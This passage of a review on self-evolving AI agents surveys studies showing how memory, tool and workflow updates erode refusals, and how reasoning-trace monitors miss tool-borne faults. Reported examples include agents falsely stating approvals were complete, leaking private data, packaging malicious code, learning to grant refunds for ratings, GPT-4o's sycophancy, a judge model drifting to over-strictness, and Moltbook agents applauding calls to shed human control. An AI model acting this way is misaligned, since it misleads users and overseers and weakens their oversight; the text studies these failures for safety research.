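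These figures are failure rates and do not measure a decline, because the experiment had no agents that faced the second task without a stored tool. Such agents might have written equally careless code. A case that Shao and colleagues added by hand shows more clearly what reuse contributes. An agent wrote a program to remove names and phone numbers from customer records and later applied it to medical records. The program left in the patients' ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify someone.

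Agents also build tools from strangers' code. Shao and colleagues made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, then asked six models to turn each sample into a tool. Qwen3-235B declined most often, rejecting 7.3% of the samples. GPT-4o rejected one (0.27%).

The workflow experiment used AFlow, a program that searches for the arrangement of steps that scores best on coding tests. After 20 rounds, accuracy had risen from 81.6% to 93.3%. The resulting workflow generated three answers independently and had the model choose among them. Refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, even though choosing among several answers sounds like a safeguard. When the three answers differed, the final step tended to select the most detailed one. In one case it rejected a harmless simulation that only printed messages and chose a program that really communicated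 with an attacker's server.

### Partial remedies

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each part. For the model, they added a short round of safety training on 1,000 examples. For memory, they told the agent that its notes were "for reference only" and that it must decide for itself. They asked agents to check outside tools for safety before packaging them, and they added an instruction to avoid harmful answers to the final step of the workflow.

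| Part | Measure | Before self-evolution | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model (Absolute-Zero, 7B base) | Safe responses on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Refusals of malicious coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools (Qwen3-235B) | Refusals to package tampered projects | Not measured | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Refusals of malicious coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

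None of the three remedies for which the agent's original behaviour was known fully restored that behaviour. The instruction about memory did not measurably reduce performance, as SE-Agent still solved 60% of its software problems. The tool remedy produced the largest gain, but the agents still accepted almost a third of the tampered projects after an explicit warning. Shao and colleagues also recommend scanning each new tool for known weaknesses and checking it again before reuse, but did not test either measure. Their workflow remedy required somebody to find the faulty step before adding the instruction, and the next round of optimization might produce a different faulty step.

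### A paired test: SEABench

In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) set out to show that an agent's own updates cause later failures. Their benchmark places a personal assistant in a simulated workspace of 89 linked files about a fictional user, including her email, calendar, finances and health records. Each agent has a counterpart that runs on the same model but cannot change itself.

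The evolving agent may write to one of three surfaces: controller files, which hold standing instructions and are always in its context; memory settings, which determine what it keeps and retrieves; or tools and skills, which are procedures it can reuse. Das and colleagues combined these three surfaces with four areas of life and four kinds of harm to make 48 task sequences. In each sequence, the agent first works through five ordinary tasks and may update itself. It gets up to three attempts at each task, with feedback on whether it completed the work but not on whether it acted safely. The researchers then freeze the agent and give both twins five safety tests. With three models (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna), this makes 720 tests.

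The evolving agents completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for their fixed twins. They failed on safety in 316 of the 720 tests, or 43.9%, while the fixed agents never did. Kimi K2.5 had the worst outcome when it could edit its tools: its completion rate was 12.5 percentage points lower than its twin's, and it was less safe.

The contrast between 316 failures and none depends on how Das and colleagues chose the tests. An agent may respond to the same task differently from one run to the next, so they searched for sequences in which harm occurred:

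1. They drafted 12 candidate learning tasks and 12 candidate safety tests for each sequence and ran each of them once.
2. They kept five learning tasks that led to a lasting change on the intended surface, and five safety tests that the fixed agent had passed.
3. A program then reworded the tasks, up to five times each. For the safety tests, it looked for wording on which the evolving agent failed and its twin did not.
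4. A model acting as judge decided whether the failure could be traced to an earlier update.

The fixed agents scored zero because the search kept tests that they passed. Such a result shows that ordinary-looking tasks can produce harmful sequences, but we can infer little from it about how often an assistant in daily use would fail.

Das and colleagues also counted failures on every version of every task that the search produced, including the versions it rejected. Each kind of agent made 3,435 attempts. The evolving agents failed 1,105 times (32.2%) and the fixed agents 833 times (24.3%). Both agents failed on 591 versions, only the evolving agent failed on 514, and only the fixed agent failed on 242. By this fairer count, self-evolution raised the number of failures by about a third.

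Even this comparison isn't neutral, because the program wrote the new versions to make the evolving agent fail but not its fixed counterpart. Many versions are also rewordings of the same task, so they provide less independent evidence than 3,435 separate tasks would. The difference is still too large to dismiss as chance. The 242 cases in which only the fixed agent failed suggest that some updates made an agent safer, although random variation could also have produced some of them.

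### How a local rule becomes a general one

Agents that could edit their tools failed most often, in 134 of 240 tests. Those that could edit their controller files failed in 93, and those that could edit their memory in 89. The ranking depends on the model. Memory editing had both the lowest failure rate for any combination of model and editable component (18.8%, Grok 4.3) and the highest (70.0%, Kimi K2.5).

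Each surface tends to fail differently. In tools, the fault is built into the code. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only if the caller asked, so every later use exposed them by default. In controller files, the fault comes from words such as "always". One of Kimi's files came to include an instruction to assume the standard limits on delegated authority when a task needed approval. Later, when asked to tell a supplier's coordinator that a record was still pending, the agent produced a packet stating that internal approvals were complete. Memory loses the conditions under which information was valid. One note contained an instruction to present reconstructed facts confidently and leave out any statement that evidence was missing. The agent then wrote up the decisions of a workshop that had no minutes.

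None of these rules began as an attempt to do harm. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, identifies this as a general pattern in which legitimate information becomes dangerous when an update gives it more permanence, authority or scope than it originally had. An observation becomes evidence, then an instruction, and finally a policy that controls what the agent's tools may do. A reviewer therefore has to check both the content of a memory and what the agent will now use it for.

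Whether a given use is a violation can be debatable. Grok 4.3 learned from paperwork about Alice's benefits to always include her full insurance numbers. Alice later asked it to send her friend Bob a casual message about being late for dinner, and her request also asked for her insurance numbers and banking details. The agent included her insurance numbers, bank balance and account number, which the benchmark counts as a privacy failure. The fixed agent left them out and passed.

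Das and colleagues used Kimi K2.5 to judge safety, although it was also one of the models being tested. Humans checked 70 of its judgements and found two false alarms and no missed failures. Shao and colleagues found that their model judge and human experts differed on at most two of 40 cases for any model. This agreement shows that the judges apply a standard consistently, but people who accept the benchmark's rule will agree on the score without settling whether an assistant should override its owner's explicit request.

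### What the agents' reasoning revealed

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which lets an overseer inspect it. Das and colleagues analysed 480 reasoning traces from Kimi K2.5. They used another model, GPT 5.6 Sol, to mark each risk in a trace, such as an unsupported claim or a private detail, and record whether the agent later corrected it. The fixed agents corrected 72.2% of the risks and the evolving agents 53.4%. The evolving agents also kept an unsupported claim in 69.6% of their traces, compared with 43.3% for their fixed twins.

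Das and colleagues built a monitor from these patterns. A statistical classifier picks out suspicious traces, and a language model then checks whether the risk is still present in the agent's latest plan. On held-out traces, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures that came from controller files or memory, but only 54.8% of those from tools. An agent that calls a faulty tool may reason normally, because the fault is in the tool's code rather than the agent's plan.

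Monitoring also requires readable reasoning traces. Das and colleagues could not analyse Grok 4.3 because its maker encrypts its reasoning. GPT 5.6 Luna provides only short summaries of its reasoning, and the share of unresolved risks in these summaries was no higher for the evolving agents. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes traces a weaker basis for oversight.

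### One bad update or many small ones

Behaviour can deteriorate through a single harmful update or through drift, the accumulated effect of many updates that each do little. Suppose drift lowers an agent's refusal rate by 0.2 percentage points per update. A test of 160 requests cannot register a change smaller than about 0.6 points, so comparing each version with the one before would seldom reveal anything. After 200 updates, the refusal rate would have fallen by 40 points, which a comparison with the original version would clearly show. A single harmful update causes a change large enough to see at once, if someone tests for the right thing before the agent acts on the update.

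Shao and colleagues ran Absolute-Zero, a self-training method, for 200 training steps, tested the models every ten steps and found that safe responses gradually declined.

In Shao and colleagues' refund experiment, a customer-service agent dealt with a simulated customer for 100 rounds and faced ten test questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. They conclude that this one event taught it to link refunds with good ratings. Their reading is plausible, but ten questions are a small test, and the event stands out only in hindsight. It is also hard to tell what the simulated customer was rewarding, because the instructions they published for it describe a shopper who gives high marks only to a sales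 agent that lies about a drone.

Pu and colleagues describe a stronger example of a single harmful update, from an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026). The experiment used Hyperagents, a system that can rewrite both a working agent and its own procedure for improving that agent. The experimenters included practice tasks involving websites whose security certificates the software could not verify, and the system responded with a standing instruction to skip the verification. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks. Further rounds of improvement on clean tasks did not correct the error, since nothing in those tasks penalised it.

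Rewards can also turn an isolated violation into a habit. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that models that initially respected their constraints increasingly ignored them when violations kept earning high rewards. In groups, the behaviour spread as agents imitated successful peers.

In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, memories of ordinary work produced a third pattern. Harmful actions increased sharply early on and then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting point. In the longest run, Qwen3-32B's rate of harmful actions rose from about 52% to just over 55% as it accumulated experience for more than 800 steps. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a continuing decline in safety, but the change amounts to roughly 20 of the 657 test cases, and some of that could be random variation.

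SEABench cannot separate these patterns because it compares the evolving agent with a twin that lacks everything the agent wrote during five tasks. The comparison shows that the updates together caused harm, but not which one did. Das and colleagues note that finding the cause would require a twin that lacked only the suspect update. They also let each agent change just one surface, whereas an assistant in real use might store a bad rule in memory and then build it into a tool.

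All these runs are short. SE-Agent had three rounds of experience and AFlow had 20. Pu and colleagues report similar limits in studies of systems that improve their own improvement procedures, with runs of two training cycles, 15 self-edits and 100 search rounds. Zhao and colleagues ran 800 steps, which a personal assistant that learned from 30 tasks a day would pass in less than a month. They leave open whether the levelling-off they observed would last under longer use or whether new kinds of failure would appear.

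## Why closed loops lose their reference

None of those experiments ran long enough to show where a self-evolving system ends up. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, tried to answer that question with a proof. They are a different group from the one behind Agent Cybernetics. They argue that a society of AI agents cannot combine three properties:

- Continuous self-evolution: the agents go on learning from their own interactions.
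- Complete isolation: they receive no human labels, corrections or other outside information.
- Safety invariance: their behaviour stays as close to human values as it was at the start.

They call this the self-evolution trilemma. Isolation is attractive because a system that needs no human labels might improve beyond what humans could teach it. The proof does not show that the combination is impossible, but it supports a weaker claim that matters for any system that learns mostly from itself.

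### Divergence and information

The proof measures safety by how far the agents' behaviour is from an ideal. Let π*(z) be the probability that ideal behaviour would give to an output z, and P(z) the probability that the agents give to it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two is

D(π*‖P) = Σ π*(z) · log₂(π*(z) / P(z))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. It is zero when the two match, and it grows when the agents seldom produce something that the ideal calls for. Suppose the household assistant should meet 90% of questions about the grandfather's health with "ask him" and answer the other 10%, which come when he is too ill to speak for himself. If it answers half of all the questions, the divergence is 0.53 bits. If it answers only 1%, the divergence is 0.21 bits, and if it never answers, the divergence is infinite. The measure therefore registers the loss of a needed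 behaviour as well as the spread of an unwanted one.

Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures how much Y reveals about X. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the family wants health news shared or kept private. If the assistant's settings always match the family's wish, they carry 1 bit of information about it. If the assistant then rewrites its settings every month and mistakenly reverses the rule one time in 20, the settings carry 0.71 bits after one rewrite and 0.09 bits after ten.

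The data processing inequality is a theorem that no processing of Y can increase the information it carries about X. The assistant therefore cannot recover the lost information by rereading its settings and reasoning about them. It has to go back to the family or to another record of what they wanted.

### How the proof runs

1. The reference is π*, the distribution of outputs that would meet human safety standards. Nearly all of its probability lies in a set of safe outputs, S.
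2. In round t, the agents together produce outputs with distribution P_t. They may filter these outputs, but only by a rule that depends on their own current state.
3. They draw N samples from P_t, and each agent adjusts its parameters to make those samples as likely as possible. They use no older data and nothing from outside.
4. A safe behaviour with probability p is missing from the whole sample with probability (1 − p)^N.
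5. When a behaviour is missing, nothing in the training data maintains it, and its probability falls.
6. A lower probability makes the behaviour more likely to be missing from the next sample, so the loss feeds on itself.

Suppose one output in 1,000 (p = 0.001) shows the assistant checking the identity of a caller who claims to be the grandfather's doctor. The chance that a sample of N = 1,000 outputs contains no such case is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If each missed round halves the probability of the behaviour, the chance of missing it again rises to 61%, and after a second miss to 78%. A sample of 10,000 outputs would reduce the chance of a miss in the first round to about 1 in 22,000.

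For a set A of rare safe behaviours, Wang and colleagues write the fifth step as

expected P_{t+1}(A) ≤ (1 − η) · P_t(A) + r_N

where η is a fraction between 0 and 1 and r_N is a remainder term. The lost probability can go to unsafe outputs, or it can go to a few common safe ones, as when the assistant answers every question about health with "ask him". Both raise the divergence from π*.

### Gaps in the proof

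The proof uses the data processing inequality as a lemma: I(π*; Θ_{t+1}) ≤ I(π*; Θ_t), where Θ_t is the state of all the agents in round t. Wang and colleagues define π* as a single fixed distribution, which makes both sides zero, because nothing can carry information about a quantity that has only one possible value. Treating π* as uncertain, as one of many standards that humans might have held, fixes this. The lemma then shows that the agents cannot gain information about human standards, but they could keep all they had. A frozen system, for example, is completely isolated and loses nothing. Isolation alone therefore does not cause decay, although this example doesn't refute the trilemma, because the system has stopped evolving.

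A system can have information about a standard without obeying it. An assistant that reliably did the opposite of what the family wanted would still carry the full 1 bit. An isolated system could also become safer without new information, by making better use of what it already holds. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that extra computation can improve access to information without breaking the inequality.

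The predicted decline therefore depends on the fifth step, which is an assumption. It is plausible, given that Shao and colleagues saw refusals fall after training only on coding exercises. But language models generalize, and practice at refusing one dangerous request may help maintain the refusal of another. To allow for this, the assumption applies only when the sample contains nothing similar to A, but it does not specify how to tell which behaviours count as similar.

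The theorem also applies only to a late stage, when π* gives A substantial weight but the agents produce A, or anything like it, at most about once per sample. The proof does not show that a system that began with good coverage must reach that stage.

Sampling can lose rare harmful outputs as easily as rare safe ones. If a model copied the frequencies in its sample, a behaviour with probability 0.001 would drop to zero 37% of the time and average about 0.0016 otherwise, so its expected probability would not change. Over many rounds, it would disappear in 999 runs out of 1,000 and become the model's only behaviour in the other one. Geneticists call this process genetic drift. Whether it makes a system less safe depends on which behaviours were rare at the start.

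Wang and colleagues also appeal to the second law of thermodynamics, treating safety as an ordered state that decays without outside energy. The proof does not use that law, and one of their own examples of decay, an agent that repeats a single sentence, is highly ordered. Several of the same researchers are more careful in a September follow-up, *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which states that the information limit does not describe how a closed loop uses up its information or when that information runs out.

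An isolated system may stay safe for a long time, but if it drifts, nothing in the loop is guaranteed to correct it. The proof holds π* fixed, so it leaves out changes in society. Those changes strengthen the case against isolation, because an isolated system cannot learn of them.

### Closed loops in the laboratory

Wang and colleagues ran two small closed systems for 20 rounds, using Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model for every agent. In the first, which used reinforcement learning, one agent wrote questions, another answered them, and each learned from the other's results. In the second, agents discussed set topics and stored summaries in a memory. The researchers tested each round's agents with 50 harmful requests, adding machine-generated strings of characters designed to defeat refusals. They also tested the agents on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that measure whether a model gives true answers.

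In the reinforcement-learning system, the average harmfulness of responses rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and truthfulness fell. In the memory system, harmfulness rose more slowly but truthfulness fell faster, perhaps because the system's summaries passed on and reinforced factual errors.

A score of 3.6 at the start means that the attack was already effective before most of the self-evolution took place. Wang and colleagues report no matching run with outside correction, so the results cannot show that isolation caused the decline. Neither system follows the update rule in the proof. Reinforcement learning rewards some outputs over others instead of imitating a whole sample, and updating a memory doesn't change the model's parameters. A direct test would count the rare safe behaviours in each round's training data and check whether those missing from the data were the first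 to fade from the model's behaviour.

The follow-up comes closer to such a test, though it measures mathematical skill. It ran six self-training methods for 15 rounds on a 4-billion-parameter model, and accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell with every method. The most basic loop's accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% in round 4 to 28.9% in round 15. Over the same rounds, the number of different correct solutions it found per problem in eight attempts fell from 2.6 to 1.4. The sampling argument predicts this narrowing. However, an appendix states that this loop compared answers with the known correct ones. If it did so during training, the loop was not fully closed, and an outside signal about correctness did not prevent the decline.

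### Moltbook

Wang and colleagues took their other evidence from Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened on January 28, 2026. They treat it as a closed society and describe six kinds of failure there:

- Agents joined an invented religion, Crustafarianism, and wrote doctrine for it.
- They applauded a post called "Wake the Machine", which urged AI to throw off human control.
- Some added detail to a thread about destroying human civilisation.
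- One posted an OpenAI access key, and others joked along.
- A bot answered a call to overthrow humanity by repeatedly praising its "architecture".
- Several agents took up a proposed machine language built from 256 logical symbols.

Wang and colleagues picked these striking posts from hundreds of thousands, and none shows an agent's behaviour changing from one update to the next.

Moltbook was also open to human influence. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) explains that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and can also post through its account themselves. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes a steadier influence, a checklist that each agent fetches from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and carries out. The researchers identified six changes to the site's instructions in 40 days, and new hard limits,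 such as caps on posting, changed agents' behaviour immediately.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent that runs on a schedule posts at fairly regular intervals, and a person who prompts it makes those intervals less regular. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were regular enough to look autonomous and 54.8% were irregular enough to suggest human influence. The first Crustafarian post came from an account with irregular timing. WinWard, the account behind "Wake the Machine", was one of four accounts that together wrote about a third of the comments in Li's initial data, almost all of them on a single day. Li attributes the four accounts to a bot farm.

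Timing is indirect evidence of how much humans prompted the agents, and *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public traces alone cannot settle the question. Li checked the method against a 44-hour shutdown of the site, but reports in one place that human-operated accounts came back first and in another that scheduled agents did. The percentages are therefore rough, but the human-written files and the downloaded checklist are enough to rule out complete isolation.

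The agents were also probably not learning much. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that an agent's later posts moved no closer to its own most popular ones than expected by chance. Commenting on a post did not make an agent's later writing more like that post. The site's average content settled within days, but individual posts remained varied, which counts against any general collapse.

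Agents also sometimes objected to one another. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, examined 39,026 posts and found that those containing instructions drew a larger share of warnings than other posts. Their method was crude because it detected both instructions and warnings by keyword. But even in Wang and colleagues' own example of the leaked key, some replies told others not to use the key and advised its owner to replace it. 10a Labs classed 18% of posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious. That is a reason for concern about such sites, but a 17-day sample with no earlier baseline cannot show that safety declined. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence for a theorem about isolated, self-evolving systems.

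### Model collapse and the value of old data

Research on model collapse offers better evidence about closed loops. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the loss of performance when successive generative models train on more and more AI-generated data. The outcome depends heavily on what happens to the original data.

Suppose a model estimates an average from n real measurements, then generates n artificial ones. The next model estimates the average from those, generates n more, and so on. Each generation adds a new sampling error of the same expected size, so the expected squared error after G generations is G times that of the first model.

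Suppose every model trains on all the data so far, including the real measurements. At generation G, the newest batch makes up 1/G of the total, so it adds only 1/G² of the original squared error. The total squared error is therefore the original multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Generation | Squared error if new data replace old | Squared error if new data join old |
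|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |
| Limit | Infinite | 1.64 |

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its title from this limit and covers a wider range of statistical models. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) also concludes that accumulating real and synthetic data avoids collapse rather than just delaying it. *Position* (2025), which discusses what researchers mean by "model collapse", points out that the share of real data can shrink towards zero as the data accumulates.

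Other results are less reassuring. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that mixing in real data generally does not prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. Part of the disagreement is over the definition of collapse. That paper compares a model trained on mixed data with one trained on the same amount of purely real data, and the first can do worse without its error growing forever. But *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that some models collapse severely even when old data are kept as new data are added.

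These results suggest that if an assistant kept its original safety examples and included them in every round of training, it could go on learning without new information from outside, and in well-behaved cases its drift would stay bounded. The trilemma's proof does not cover this arrangement because its agents train only on their latest samples. The protection lasts only as long as the agent cannot edit or delete the stored examples, and those examples describe what people wanted when they were collected.

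### What counts as an outside source

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, extend the inequality to loops that receive an outside signal:

I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S | Z_t)

X is the standard the model should learn, Z_t is the model in round t, and S is the signal. The last term is the information the signal provides about X beyond what the model already contains. If it is zero, the model cannot learn anything new about the standard. If it is positive, the model can improve, but the formula does not guarantee that it will.

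The signal can come from a tool as well as a person. A proof checker can check whether a model's proof is valid, and a compiler can check whether its code will build. New questions can also help. In the follow-up by Wang, Li and colleagues, adding outside mathematics problems raised the average score on seven tests from 53.6% to 55.7%, although the model still wrote and checked the solutions itself. No tool can check what a family considers private, so that signal has to come from the family. Of the remedies in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, human review and fresh real data would supply it, and rollback would restore an earlier copy of it. More random sampling and periodic forgetting, which the paper also suggests, add no information about what people want.

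A second model is an outside source only if it does not change along with the first. Li, Sun and Deng describe a judge model from their own unpublished work that inferred standards from conversations, assessed replies against them and trained on its own assessments. The replies stayed the same from round to round, but the judge accepted fewer and fewer until it rejected nearly all of them. Each critique looked reasonable by itself. They give no figures, but the example shows that a closed loop can drift towards excessive strictness as well as towards harm.

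Random errors in the signal tend to cancel out over many updates, while a consistent bias accumulates. If only the parents rate the household assistant, their preference for detailed answers affects every update, however carefully they rate.

Freezing the judge stops it from drifting, but a judge frozen before Maya's sixteenth birthday would keep pushing the assistant back towards rules the family has given up. Fresh ratings from the family would avoid that problem, but they are only partly an outside source, because a year of living with the assistant has helped shape the family's opinions.

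## When a system changes the society it learns from

The family's ratings change the household assistant, and the assistant changes the family in turn. This loop is called performative feedback. Under some simplifying assumptions, we can calculate whether such a loop stabilises or diverges. This calculation does not establish whether the stable state is good, and we cannot determine that from data collected inside the loop.

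### Retraining on people's responses

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. The bank charges a high interest rate to an applicant who looks risky, and the high rate makes default more likely. They describe the general loop in four steps:

1. The developers deploy a model with settings θ.
2. People respond to it, which produces data with the distribution D(θ).
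3. The developers retrain. They choose the settings that give the lowest average loss on those data, where loss is a measure of error.
4. They deploy the new settings, and people respond again.

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it has caused returns the same model. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of settings θ on an example z, the stable settings θ_PS satisfy

θ_PS = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ_PS)

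Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly people respond to the model, as the most that the data can shift when θ changes by one unit. The loss curves upward around its lowest point at a rate of at least γ, and its slope changes by at most β when the model or the data shifts by one unit. A change of one unit in the deployed model therefore moves the next model by at most εβ/γ. The changes shrink with each retraining if this ratio is less than 1, but may continue indefinitely if it is 1 or more.

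Some feedback loops have no stable point. Suppose drivers avoid any road that an app predicts will be busy and crowd onto any road that it predicts will be clear. Every forecast is then wrong, and retraining makes the app alternate between the two predictions.

For a worked example, let θ be the number of unprompted updates a week that the household assistant sends about where people are. Without the assistant, the family would want 10. Each update they receive gets them used to hearing such things and adds ε to the number they want. Once a month, the developers reset the assistant to the latest number:

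θ′ = 10 + εθ

| Retrainings | Updates a week if ε = 0.5 | Updates a week if ε = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 21 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 33.1 |
| 5 | 19.7 | 77.2 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 185.3 |

If the loss is squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition for convergence is ε < 1. With ε = 0.5, the number settles at 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. With ε = 1.1, each increase is 10% larger than the one before, so the number grows without limit.

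In the stable case, the developers would see zero error, because the family wants 20 updates and gets 20, and retraining changes nothing. But the loop has raised the number of updates the family wants from 10 to 20, and the error would be zero whether or not that change was good for them. A record of what they wanted before they used the assistant would show the change, but not whether it was an improvement.

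### Accurate predictions and better outcomes

A stable model is not always the most accurate one the developers could deploy. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss on the data that results from deploying it. They illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction.

Suppose that 70% of a group of borrowers would repay if nobody made a prediction, and that a more confident prediction of repayment makes repayment somewhat more likely. If μ = ε = 0.2 in the formula, the stable model predicts that 75% will repay, and 75% do. The optimal model predicts 83%, and 77% repay. The optimal model exaggerates, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its prediction makes the borrowers' behaviour more predictable. Here the exaggeration happens to help the borrowers. If the model had predicted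 default, exaggerating would have lowered its error in the same way, by pushing borrowers towards default.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models are close together when people respond weakly and the loss has a suitable shape. Otherwise, they can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss of all, which developers would mistake for success if they checked only for convergence.

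### Populations with habits

The original theory assumes that people respond only to the current model. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the response depend on people's previous state as well, and habit can turn a stable loop into an unstable one. Suppose the number of updates the family wants depends on what it wanted last month as well as on what it receives:

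next wish = 10 + ε × last wish + ε × θ

The developers set θ to the most recent wish, so the two effects add up and the loop converges only if ε is below 0.5. At ε = 0.4, it settles at 50 updates a week, compared with about 17 without the habit. At ε = 0.5, where the simpler loop settled at 20, the number of weekly updates rises by 10 every month without end.

Brown and colleagues also consider people who respond slowly. If the family moves only a tenth of the way towards its new preference each month, the loop with ε = 0.5 still ends at 20, but it moves from 10 to 10.5 in the first month and takes over a year to cover half the distance. Comparing each month with the one before would miss this change, as it misses slow drift in an agent's refusals.

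People may also adapt at different speeds. Brown and colleagues simulated loan applicants in three groups, each starting with the same credit records of 18,357 people. One group reacted to the bank's latest model, and the other two reacted to models one and two rounds old. Over the first ten rounds, the fastest group received about 2% more favourable predictions than the slowest. Waiting for every group to catch up before retraining the model made little difference to this gap, but it meant retraining less often.

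More recent work has loosened the assumptions. A neural network's loss is not a convex (bowl-shaped) function of its parameters, so *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) treats people as responding to the network's predictions rather than to its parameters. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) lets the data depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models. It defines a sequence of models as stable if no single fixed model would have had lower error on the resulting data. This standard is weaker than requiring the models to converge, and it still measures their error rather than their effect on people.

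A developer could instead minimise the loss over the long run. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a decision problem in which the population is the state and each deployed model is an action. A system that solved this problem well would choose models partly for how they changed people, which may be worse than changing them by accident.

Developers need a value for ε to apply any of these results. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to verify that a population responds by a fixed rule, let alone to measure how strongly it responds. In the family, ε would differ from person to person and would probably change as Maya grew up.

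### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

People's reactions can push a model in a bad direction, as a case from April 2025 shows. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's developers trained, tested and released the update, so the system did not change itself.

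OpenAI had combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers as an extra reward signal in the model's reinforcement learning. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

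Before release, the new model's scores on fixed sets of questions looked good, and a small group of users who tried it in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it chose to trust the positive results over the testers' impressions. The comparison test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had used in training. If those ratings favoured flattery, they would have made a flattering model look better in the test as well.

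The release began on Thursday, April 24 and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that the behaviour was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good.

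The case illustrates one half of the loop, in which people's reactions shape the model. The update was in use for only a few days, so the case does not show the other half, in which the model changes what people want and later learns from that change. OpenAI touched on this second half in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), when it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

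### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that the full loop could fix a society's beliefs in place. Language models learn what people believe, repeat it with added authority, and then learn from people who have become more confident in those beliefs. In lock-in, one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade.

Their mathematical model has one AI adviser and N − 1 people, all estimating the same unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements of it and also consults the AI, which forms its estimate partly from everyone's stated beliefs. The people treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions, so they count those opinions twice. They then report their updated beliefs to the AI, and the cycle repeats.

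Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as no less reliable than one's own. The group locks in to a wrong answer if

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

The left side is the factor by which recycled confidence grows on each trip from the people to the AI and back. When the factor is above 1, this confidence grows exponentially, while evidence from new measurements accumulates only steadily, so early errors outweigh all later measurements. In Qiu and colleagues' simulations, all 15 runs with a factor of 1.1 converged on a false value, while runs with a factor of 0.9 moved towards the truth. If the two weights are equal, the factor exceeds 1 when both are above 0.1 for a group of 100 people, or above 0.5 for the household assistant and a family of four.

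The theorem proves that the group's estimate misses the truth, but not that the error is large. It also applies only to questions with a correct answer. It could apply to a family's belief about which medicine is safe, but a family's view of privacy has no correct value that measurements would reveal, so extending the result from facts to values is an analogy. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to give each opinion less weight in larger groups, and that fact-checking and sources of AI knowledge independent of humans could move a society away from lock-in.

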